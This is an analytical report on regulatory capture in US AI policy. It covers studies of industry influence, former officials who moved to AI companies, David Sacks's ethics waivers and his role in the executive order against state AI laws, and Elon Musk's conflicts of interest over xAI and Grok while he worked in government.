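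Investors with shares in several laboratories, and chipmakers that sell to all of them, look more like FDA committee members with ties to both an applicant and its competitors. They may well be more neutral about the contract than either chief executive. A testing rule that delays every developer is different, because an investor in five laboratories would bear the cost at all five. FDA committees usually face one applicant whose gain is a competitor's loss, so the research offers little guidance on industry-wide rules, which make up much of AI policy.

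The committees also worked under stricter conditions than most people who advise governments on AI. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes how members disclose their finances on a form, which the FDA checks for conflicts. The agency can keep out people with large stakes, so Pham-Kanter's estimates may be lower than they would have been without screening. At the median meeting, only about 13 percent of members reported a conflict, whereas most members of a council made up mainly of technology executives have a stake. The committees' votes were also recorded, so a researcher could count them fifteen years later, which isn't possible for advice given informally, such as at a dinner with the president.

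### Studies of influence on AI policy

Because few AI rules are in force, researchers have had few chances to make before-and-after comparisons, and most have instead studied the channels through which companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interview sessions in early 2024 with AI policy experts, most of them American, from government, universities and civil society. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

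Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Experts in 13 interviews named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Influence over academic research came up in 10 interviews, and control of information, such as withholding details of how a model was trained, came up in nine. In seven interviews, experts mentioned status, saying that some politicians want to be close to famous technology executives and give their views extra weight.

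Most of those interviewed did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They disagreed about what capture would mean because they proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. That disagreement makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard harder to apply. Because there were only 17 interviews, the counts are better read as a list of things to look for than as a ranking.

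Federal agencies invite written comments on proposed rules and keep them on the public record. A company could use these comments to swamp officials with technical material that only its own staff can assess. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related rules and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Self-citation was common in every group, though a small number of organisations accounted for over half of it.

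Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. But they measured only what commenters sent, and agencies may give a short letter from a large company more weight than a long one from a university. Earlier work they review found that business comments disproportionately influence final rules. A company with better access may also make its best arguments outside the comment process.

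Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), reach a far more alarming conclusion and urge the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles (75 of them from Reuters) for these mechanisms, and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which includes disputed readings of copyright, privacy and labour law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

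The list is useful, but its idea of capture is much wider than Carpenter and Moss's. For example, a company that stretches copyright law may be breaking it without having any influence over the officials who enforce it. Counts from news stories also depend on what journalists choose to cover. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

### Officials who join AI companies

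Movement from government into AI companies is easier to count. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, launched a tracker in August 2026. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration staff who had gone to the AI industry, including to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In the group's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) describes the revolving door as one of the industry's tools for getting lax rules and lucrative contracts.

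The number of moves is considerable, but the tracker doesn't show whether it is unusual, because it gives no comparison with other industries or with officials who went elsewhere. Its definition of the industry includes venture capital firms, lobbying groups and consultancies with AI clients. Many of the people listed also had little choice about leaving government, since a new president replaces the previous one's appointees. The group accepts that civil service cuts pushed out others who had meant to stay, but says they could have found jobs outside AI.

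Anthropic's recruits have attracted the most political attention. Those named by The Daily Beast include Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser. Kelly was also the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the centre that now tests frontier models. She knows how the government tests models and now works for a company whose models it tests. O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that the hires aggravated Trump officials working on AI. In mid-2025, the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job.

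OpenAI has recruited from both parties. In September 2026 it announced three hires to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). One was Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and a daughter of Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer. Dean Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. By August 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

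Ball's case illustrates how hard it is to infer influence from a career. He had already argued against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published three months before the plan, so the OpenAI job can't explain where his views came from. But the job may still reward them. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies support people whose sincere beliefs happen to match their own, and don't have to pay anyone to change their mind. If officials notice which beliefs lead to good jobs, that could affect policy even if no one makes a corrupt decision.

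People also move from industry into government. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, runs the federal personnel office under Trump, Common Dreams reports. In a less direct connection, Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown University research centre, served in Biden's White House in 2021 and 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the same centre to help write AI policy. A major investor in Anthropic had funded the centre, which some people regard as a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A grant to a former workplace is a weaker private interest than shares or a job offer, and the policies that Anthropic liked had many other supporters.

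### Weak rules or rules that protect incumbents

People who think AI companies have too much influence often disagree about what the companies want. In Stigler's account of capture, established firms seek rules that keep newcomers out. Moss and Carpenter think that "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken or prevent rules, is probably more common today. One reason is that modern health, safety and environmental rules cover many industries, so they mostly impose costs and rarely give any single industry control over who can enter it.

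The best-known accusation of the first kind came in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay on why people should fear what AI might become. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

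Dario Amodei answered a week later. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He wrote that start-ups were also among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also said the company would prefer a single national standard to differing state laws.

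The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to raise costs for competitors its own size. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to adopt what it already does, because it then has little more to spend while its competitors must catch up. SB 53 fits that description, since Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023. But writing and publishing a safety plan is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the requirement would do little to disadvantage OpenAI or Google.

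By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks had evidence of action, since Anthropic openly backed the law. He had no evidence of the intent he alleged, and he did not show that the law worked against the public. A rule that favours large firms may still be worth having. Drug companies, for example, must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised by Conversable Economist (2022), accepts that such rules can reduce competition and still do good on balance.

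In March 2026 Sacks combined the charge with the complaint about Anthropic's recruits. According to the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026), he shared a 2024 interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden officials had planned to restrict AI to a few large companies under government control. Sacks said that Anthropic had since hired the officials responsible. If the plan existed, it would have resembled the entry control that Stigler described. The evidence in the interview is Andreessen's own account, and his firm funds start-ups that such a plan would have shut out. Wei and colleagues warn that companies' accusations of capture often serve the accuser's interests too.

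The experts interviewed were mostly worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three mentioned that companies might use regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses and so had no market to protect, a reason that is weaker now. The other thought that legal barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. That cost does keep out most start-ups, but a developer may still want rules against free downloadable models, whose users pay nothing towards the training.

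Ball, who wants less regulation than most of those experts do, agrees with them that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more that doctors, lawyers, teachers or media companies, all of whom could lose income to AI, might try to turn a central regulator against it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger comes from the technology companies, because lawmakers who don't understand the technology must ask the dominant firms to explain it.

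The two kinds of capture affect legislation differently. A licence that only existing developers could realistically obtain would be much stronger evidence for Sacks's charge than a duty to publish safety plans. Corrosive capture would show in deleted tests, voluntary wording and long delays, and sometimes in the absence of any law. Corrosive capture is harder to prove, because an official who sincerely dislikes regulation would produce the same result.

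## David Sacks as White House AI adviser

David Sacks appears to sincerely dislike AI regulation. He advised the president on it for fourteen months while remaining a partner in a firm with stakes in hundreds of technology companies.

Sacks worked at PayPal with Elon Musk, later invested in Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and started the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. In 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). That December Trump named him adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported that Sacks would not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets but would have to recuse himself from matters that could affect them. In March 2025 he received waivers that released him from much of that duty.

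Sacks held the job part-time. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), cites press reports that Trump's team scaled the role back because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or become a full-time employee. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. He became a special government employee (SGE) and took no government salary.

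### The crypto waiver

White House Counsel David Warrington signed the first waiver on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after Sacks started work. By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, including at least $85 million of his own. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) lists Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana among the assets sold, along with shares in Coinbase and Robinhood. Sacks was still selling a few other holdings, which made up less than 0.1 percent of his investment assets, according to NBC New York.

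Sacks kept shares in private crypto companies, which are harder to sell. His stake in BitGo, which stores crypto for clients, was worth about 2.5 percent of his total assets, and his stake in the Bitcoin software developer Lightning Labs about 1.1 percent. Warren's letter puts all his private crypto holdings at under 3.8 percent of his investment assets.

Warrington accepted that Sacks could affect the value of these companies but concluded that the holdings were "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of Sacks's work, the test in section 208(b)(1). He relied on the percentage, and Warren had to ask the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) what the total was. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) describes Sacks as a billionaire. If his investment assets came to $1 billion, 3.8 percent of them would be $38 million.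 Without a waiver, an official working on an industry-wide rule can own at most $50,000 of shares in the affected companies, and only if the shares trade publicly.

The Lever quotes the main grant in the waiver, which covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This grant let Sacks work on rules for the whole industry, but it would not have let him work on a contract for BitGo or an investigation of it, because those matters have specific parties.

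Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 to regulate stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency meant to keep a constant price of $1. BitGo, which works with companies that issue stablecoins, advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules, and in September it filed to sell shares to the public. The New York Times calculated that Craft's 7.8 percent stake in BitGo would be worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that the act gave BitGo no specific benefit. That may be true, since BitGo's competitors could use the same rules, but Sacks needed the waiver because a rule for a whole industry can enrich someone who owns part of it. Craft sold its stake in BitGo in 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project.

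### Counting the AI holdings

Sacks also received his AI waiver in March 2025, but the White House did not post it online until 13 June, as Axios (2025) reported. For at least ten weeks, the public could not read the terms on which he was making AI policy. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said he had stayed out of any matter that could affect his finances until he had sold the conflicting interest or received a waiver.

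According to the waiver, Sacks and Craft were selling their stakes in large AI companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI. The White House said Sacks had sold or begun selling "over 99 percent" of the holdings that could raise a conflict. But The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments, held directly or through Craft, and found that 449 had ties to AI.

Both figures could be accurate. Suppose an investor owns $100 million of Meta shares and $1 million stakes in each of 40 start-ups, which ethics lawyers classify as ordinary software companies. If she sells the Meta shares, the White House can say she has sold all her conflicting holdings, while a newspaper can report that she still has stakes in 40 AI companies.

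The White House labelled only 11 of the 449 companies as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware makers. Forty-one companies had "AI" in their names. The White House listed the data analysis company Palantir as "software as a service", although Palantir advertises AI-powered automation on its website. In one waiver, the White House said that many of the software companies did not use AI in a material way in their core business, but that many were likely to do so in the future.

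That explanation is weak for shares in start-ups. Investors value a young company largely by what they expect it to become, so a policy that speeds up AI adoption can raise its value today. But the newspaper's method probably overstates how much Sacks had at stake, because many software companies mentioned AI on their websites by 2025, and a count treats a tiny holding the same as a large one. The public filings do not give the value of the remaining holdings or the dates of the sales, so outsiders cannot work out how much Sacks stood to gain.

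He also stayed on the board of Glue, a start-up he co-founded that sells an AI-assisted chat service. Under section 208, he had to treat Glue's financial interests as his own because he was a director. Hoffman said Sacks had left other boards but stayed on this one because "it was allowed".

Sacks's White House title also helped advertise one of his firm's investments, a benefit that did not depend on policy. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reported that Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors, announced $22 million in funding in July 2025 and described Craft as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". Vultron's chief executive said the company had secured the money before Sacks joined the government.

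Sacks had also wanted his podcast, *All-In*, to host the July event where Trump presented the administration's AI Action Plan. The podcast's organisers asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, objected to the podcast being the only host, and the organisers of another conference joined it. Hoffman said that *All-In* lost money on the event and that the reception never took place. Wiles's intervention seems to have worked, though she acted as a political manager worried about appearances, not on behalf of an ethics office.

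### Who approved the waivers

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. The comparison is partly fair, because an official who stays within a valid waiver does not violate section 208, but Congress meant every waiver to have that effect. Clark's stronger criticism is that these waivers lacked rigorous, objective analysis. The crypto waiver relied on a percentage of an undisclosed total, and the AI waiver classified hundreds of start-ups by what they were doing at the time. Clark also said the aim was to let Sacks profit from his position, but the public evidence doesn't establish that motive.

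Sacks responded angrily to the newspaper's investigation of 30 November 2025. In a post, he called it a "nothing burger" and said he had debunked the accusations in detail over five months (Ha, *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*, 2025). His lawyers said that the reporters had ignored ethics guidance (The Block, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*, 2025). OpenAI's Sam Altman was among the executives who defended him, writing "I am grateful we have him" (AFP, *David Sacks*, 2025). OpenAI was then lobbying for limits on state AI laws, which Sacks also wanted.

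On his podcast, Sacks said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. This is plausible, because AI companies were rising in value and special government employees can't defer the tax on such sales. But that cost would not remove his financial interest in the shares he kept.

Sacks also said that OGE had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. Hoffman gave a narrower account, in which OGE decided that Sacks should sell stakes in certain types of AI company but not others. OGE may well have agreed with the White House, but it did not have the final say. Warrington wrote in the crypto waiver that the White House had consulted OGE, as the law requires, and that the decision belonged to the White House.

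OGE's role is harder to judge because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director about a month before Warrington signed. In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the acting director when the White House had consulted the office, what the office had recommended and whether the White House had followed its advice. She and Representative Melanie Stansbury later introduced a bill that would have required OGE's agreement for such waivers. The bill would also have made Sacks's financial disclosure public, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Warren's office.

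### Counting to 130 days

On 17 September 2025, Warren, Stansbury and six colleagues wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit for a special government employee (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). They counted from 20 January. Sacks would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. They sent the letter on the 167th business day.

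These dates show when he could have passed the limit, not that he did. If Sacks had worked half of the 167 business days, as he had planned, he would have worked about 84 days. To pass 130 days without working weekends, he would have needed to work almost four days a week.

Sacks could have come closer to the limit on his days of service than his travel schedule suggested. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between the two coasts to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted the days he did his government job. But under OGE's guidance, an hour-long policy call from California counts as a full day. The lawmakers therefore asked whether he had held meetings or answered official emails outside Washington. They also asked for a list of every day he had served and the name of the person keeping count, and gave him until 1 October to reply.

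They argued that only his SGE status allowed Craft to keep paying him. This seems overstated, at least under section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work, because that section also exempts officials who serve without a government salary. Being a regular employee would have mattered more if Sacks had wanted to represent Craft or its companies before federal agencies. Working a 131st day would not have automatically changed his status, provided the White House had made its original estimate in good faith.

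Sacks said in a television interview on 26 March 2026 that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee (SGE), Reuters reported. An administration official confirmed his departure. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that he had not served the 130 days consecutively. He moved to the president's science council as co-chair.

If Sacks meant that he had worked 130 days since the inauguration, he had averaged about two days a week. If he meant 130 days in the previous 365, the average was two and a half, not counting any work in early 2025. Both would be lawful and consistent with a half-time job. But his colleagues had reason to see him as more than an occasional adviser, and one had reportedly said in September that he had "no intention of leaving".

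### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge or discourage state AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave Sacks's office a role in all six sections that required action.

| Section | Measure | Part for the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto |
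|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general creates a task force to sue over state AI laws | Advises on which laws to challenge |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws | Advises on the list |
| 5 | Commerce withholds some broadband money from states on the list, and other agencies consider similar conditions on grants | Advises on the other grants |
| 6 | The communications regulator considers a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws | Advises on the proceeding |
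| 7 | The consumer protection regulator explains when federal law overrides state rules on AI output | Advises on the statement |
| 8 | White House advisers draft a law for Congress | Drafts it jointly with the science adviser |

Sacks had access that ordinary lobbyists lacked. A company could ask the Justice Department to sue Colorado, but the department had to consult him about which laws to challenge. He had also pushed for the order itself. Michigan Public reports that the White House shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, and the Revolving Door Project says he wrote the final version.

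The order's main effect was to put federal lawyers and money behind companies that objected to state AI laws, though it cancelled none of those laws by itself. The attorney general announced the task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline, in the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

The most visible beneficiary was Musk's xAI. On 9 April it sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to decisions disfavouring people in protected groups. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined xAI's side. According to Proskauer (2026), a law firm then advising employers to prepare for the Colorado act, this was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*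 (2026) notes that the Colorado law was the only state law Trump had named in the order.

Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that federal officials were still citing Colorado's law in a new proposal in July, although the state had already repealed it. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way when xAI sued.

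In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The order's exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI apply only to the law that Trump wanted from Congress, and the section on lawsuits has none.

None of this closely ties the order to Sacks's own finances. The White House said in 2025 that he was selling his xAI shares, and he left his post before the department joined the Colorado case. Section 208 doesn't cover the interests of a former colleague such as Musk.

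Craft probably gained something from the order, because it has invested in hundreds of software companies and benefits if they have fewer state rules to follow. Trump also wrote in the order that differing state laws particularly burdened start-ups. But some of those laws hardly affected start-ups. California's SB 53, for example, covers only developers of frontier models, and only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety plans. The best evidence of a private motive would have been a clause favouring one of Craft's companies over its competitors, and the order contains none.

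The order also had powerful supporters with reasons to want it apart from Sacks's investments. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. OpenAI and Google are competitors, but both would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, so neither had much reason to warn the president that the other was arguing from self-interest.

Trump's own views explain the order's direction. He had revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, then issued further orders and the AI Action Plan. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) summarises these actions. Sacks helped draft the plan, so it is poor evidence of what Trump would have done without him. The January revocation is better evidence because it came within days of Sacks starting work.

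Trump's views don't explain why the White House shelved the idea several times before adopting it. The order faced resistance from both parties and from some of Trump's supporters, so his dislike of regulation didn't guarantee it. Sacks's persistence and the companies' lobbying probably helped. Sacks's investments don't explain the change either, because he already had them when the White House was turning him down.

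Steve Bannon, the president's former chief strategist, had lobbied against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. He told NPR that he worried more about Sacks's judgement than about the conflicts of interest. The evidence on this order fits Bannon's view, because an adviser with the same opinions and no shares would probably have pressed for the same policy.

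## Elon Musk in government while running xAI

Like Sacks, Elon Musk was a special government employee (SGE), but his stake in AI was more direct. He advised the president from January to May 2025 while running xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Who judged his conflicts

In November 2024 Trump's transition team announced that Musk would lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body meant to cut federal spending and staff. Trump created it by executive order on his first day in office, without naming an administrator. In February 2025, after Democratic state attorneys general challenged Musk's role in court, the White House filed a declaration by Joshua Fisher. Fisher described Musk as a senior adviser to the president who was not part of DOGE, Fortune (2025) reports. The administration also told the court that Musk had no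 formal authority to make government decisions. The White House later named Amy Gleason as DOGE's acting administrator, according to Cooney of PBS.

That description may have helped in the lawsuit, but it did not exempt Musk from section 208, which covers advice as well as decisions. If he had recommended that an agency buy Grok, he could have broken the law.

The White House left it to Musk to spot his own conflicts. On 5 February, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said he would "excuse himself" if he came across a conflict with the contracts and funding that DOGE was overseeing (Associated Press, 2025). In a statement quoted in NBC News' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk and potential conflicts*, she also said that all special government employees were filling out the appropriate paperwork and receiving ethics briefings.

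In April, *Calculating Risk* (2025), by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported no indication that Musk had filed a financial disclosure, recused himself, sold any assets or received a waiver. This doesn't prove that he did none of these things, because most special government employees file confidentially and a recusal does not have to be in writing. But the White House could have answered the criticism by naming one contract that Musk had stayed out of, and the staff said the White House had given Congress no relevant documents despite numerous requests.

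Musk appeared with Trump at a farewell press conference on 30 May, 130 days after the inauguration. He would have reached the 130-day limit on service as a special government employee only if he had worked almost every day, including weekends.

### The feud with OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and later fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared vision of a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his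 own AI company.

The case was pending the whole time Musk was in government, so any federal decision about OpenAI concerned both his competitor and his opponent in court. Section 208 would have covered such a decision only if it had a direct and predictable effect on his finances, as a contract for ChatGPT that excluded Grok probably would. Hostility to Altman would not bring a decision under Section 208, although it could be a reason to doubt Musk's impartiality.

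The case went to trial in 2026. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Because the ruling was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether Altman was right about Musk's motives. Musk said he would appeal.

His companies have brought two other cases against OpenAI:

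- xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The company filed a notice of appeal in July.
- SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now known, sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices. It has settled with Apple but is still pursuing its antitrust claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

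The lawsuits make the conflict of interest unusually easy to document, but there is no public evidence that Musk used his government post to harm OpenAI.

### Grok inside the agencies

There is more evidence that Musk's team promoted his product, though most of it comes from unnamed sources. A Reuters investigation of 23 May 2025, reprinted by InnovationAus as *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, cited three people familiar with the matter. One said DOGE was using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data and prepare reports. The other two said that over the previous two months DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, although the department had not approved it.

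A Homeland Security spokesperson denied this, saying DOGE had not pushed employees to use "any particular tools or products". The Pentagon said its DOGE team had not been "directed" to use any AI tools, including Grok. Musk, the White House and xAI did not respond to Reuters. The reporters could not establish what data DOGE had put into Grok, whether Homeland Security staff had followed the instruction, or whether the government would have had to pay.

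Homeland Security's records show that the department had approved tools from some of xAI's competitors. Under a Biden-era policy, its staff could use ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and a Grammarly tool for non-sensitive work. In May 2025 officials abruptly cut off access to all commercial AI tools, two of the sources said, because they suspected workers of using them with sensitive data. OpenAI and Anthropic lost users as a result, but the ban would have kept Grok out too, so it does not look like a favour to Musk.

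Access to government data could have been worth more to xAI than the sales. Specialists told Reuters that the data might help train Grok, or that Musk might learn non-public details of contracts at agencies his companies did business with. According to xAI's website, the company may monitor Grok's users for "specific business purposes". It is not known whether xAI received any government data through DOGE.

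Representative Beyer, a Democrat, and his colleagues wrote to the administration about a DOGE staff member who also worked for SpaceX and had reportedly built an AI assistant for other DOGE staff. It ran on xAI's Grok-2 model, and he hosted it on his own website. If the report is accurate, DOGE staff were using Musk's model through a site the government didn't control, but the report doesn't establish what they typed into it.

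DOGE also used products from Musk's competitors. The Revolving Door Project, which is highly critical of Musk, says that DOGE affiliates used Meta's Llama model to search federal workers' email for "disloyalty" and AI hosted by Microsoft to analyse Education Department spending. So DOGE's enthusiasm for AI was not just a way of selling Grok. Under section 208, urging every agency to use more AI is probably broad policy, while telling one department to adopt Grok is much closer to a particular matter.

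Even then, Musk's liability would depend on his own role. Richard Painter, a former ethics counsel to President George W. Bush, told Reuters that Musk could have violated section 208 if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. Painter said that if DOGE staff had promoted Grok on their own to please Musk, that would be ethically problematic but not a violation. None of Reuters's sources said that Musk gave the order. He may not have needed to, since everyone on his team knew he owned xAI.

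### What the inquiries found

Democrats led the main congressional inquiries into Musk's conflicts. As the minority party in both chambers, they could not issue subpoenas on their own, so they relied heavily on press reports and public records. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Musk's companies in February 2025. X, the social network that xAI bought in March, replied that it took its legal obligations on conflicts seriously. In April, Blumenthal (2025) complained of "abjectly inadequate cooperation".

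His staff on the investigations subcommittee counted 65 actual or potential federal actions against Musk and his companies at the time of the inauguration, across 11 agencies. They estimated the potential liability in 40 of these at $2.37 billion. The staff called the figure conservative because it left out 25 matters and costs such as legal fees. But they added up possible penalties without considering how likely the government was to win. The total includes $281 million for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, which assumes the company would have to give up all the money it raised in 2023 and also pay a fine.

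The estimate also has little to do with competition between AI developers. The largest sum in its summary, $1.19 billion, concerns Tesla's statements about its self-driving features. The estimate is useful evidence of how many agencies had power over Musk's businesses while he was helping to cut their staff, but it doesn't show that xAI gained an advantage over OpenAI.

In June Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a list of 130 actions from Musk's time in government, *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), and noted that not all of them broke the law. Five concern AI:

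- Musk and DOGE wanted agencies to rely more on AI, which could bring xAI business.
- Agencies were increasingly using Grok to analyse federal data.
- The administration targeted the Library of Congress, which some people thought might weaken resistance to training AI on copyrighted works.
- Trump pushed out the head of the Copyright Office soon after it published a report on how AI companies may be breaking copyright law.
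- Musk urged a House committee to support the AI industry's energy needs.

The last three would help OpenAI and Google as much as xAI. They may be evidence that the industry had influence, but not that Musk gained at his competitors' expense.

The Grok entry would be more serious if true, but it overstates the evidence. Warren's office wrote that Grok "is being trained on government data" and linked to the Reuters investigation, in which specialists said only that this could happen.

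The list's introduction also states that Musk's net worth had risen by over $100 billion since Election Day. The Washington Examiner's *Warren report accuses Musk of increasing net worth by over $100 billion* objected that most analysts thought he had lost a lot of money in his last months in the job. Both could be true, because Warren's office started counting 11 weeks before the inauguration. Either way, a change in his total wealth is weak evidence of how his decisions affected xAI.

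Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, can demand documents that minority members of Congress cannot. Trump fired 19 of them within days of taking office. According to the subcommittee's minority staff, at least two of their offices had open inquiries involving Musk's companies. One concerned Neuralink's animal experiments, and the other concerned Starlink terminals the US had supplied to Ukraine. The staff conceded that the second seemed to be more about USAID's conduct than Starlink's. Neither inquiry involved xAI, so the firings did not end a known investigation into Grok, but they weakened the offices best placed to start one.

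### A cheap deal that competitors also had

On 25 September 2025, almost four months after Musk left government, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents. The offer runs for 18 months, until March 2027, and xAI promised engineers to help agencies set up the models (GSA, 2025).

The agreement was part of OneGov, a programme in which the government negotiates as a single buyer. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reports that OpenAI was already charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT, and that Meta, Anthropic and Google had also joined the programme. SlashGear's *US Government Signs Deal To Use Elon Musk's Grok AI* adds that Anthropic also charged about $1 and Meta charged nothing. A hundred agencies buying Grok would bring in $42,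 so xAI, like its competitors, presumably wanted users and later contracts more than the revenue.

The xAI agreement is weak evidence of favouritism. Musk's company got much the same opportunity as its competitors and got it later, after reported delays that FedScoop linked to controversies at xAI. Musk's friendship with the president does not easily explain the deal either, because the two men had publicly fallen out by then. The 18-month term, the longest for any AI agreement in the programme, might help xAI keep its users, but it also obliges the company to supply its models for almost nothing for longer.

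The agreement is less useful for judging what happened in the spring. If Reuters's sources are right, DOGE staff were telling officials to use Grok, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a comparable team inside the government. Later access for everyone doesn't make that fair, but it suggests that any advantage xAI gained was small or short-lived, at least in the civilian agencies. The Pentagon's agreement with xAI, worth up to $200 million, involved far more money.

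### Influence without a post

Section 208 stopped applying to Musk when he left government. Former officials still cannot represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case they handled in office. But this restriction doesn't cover industry-wide rules, so he was free to lobby on AI policy.

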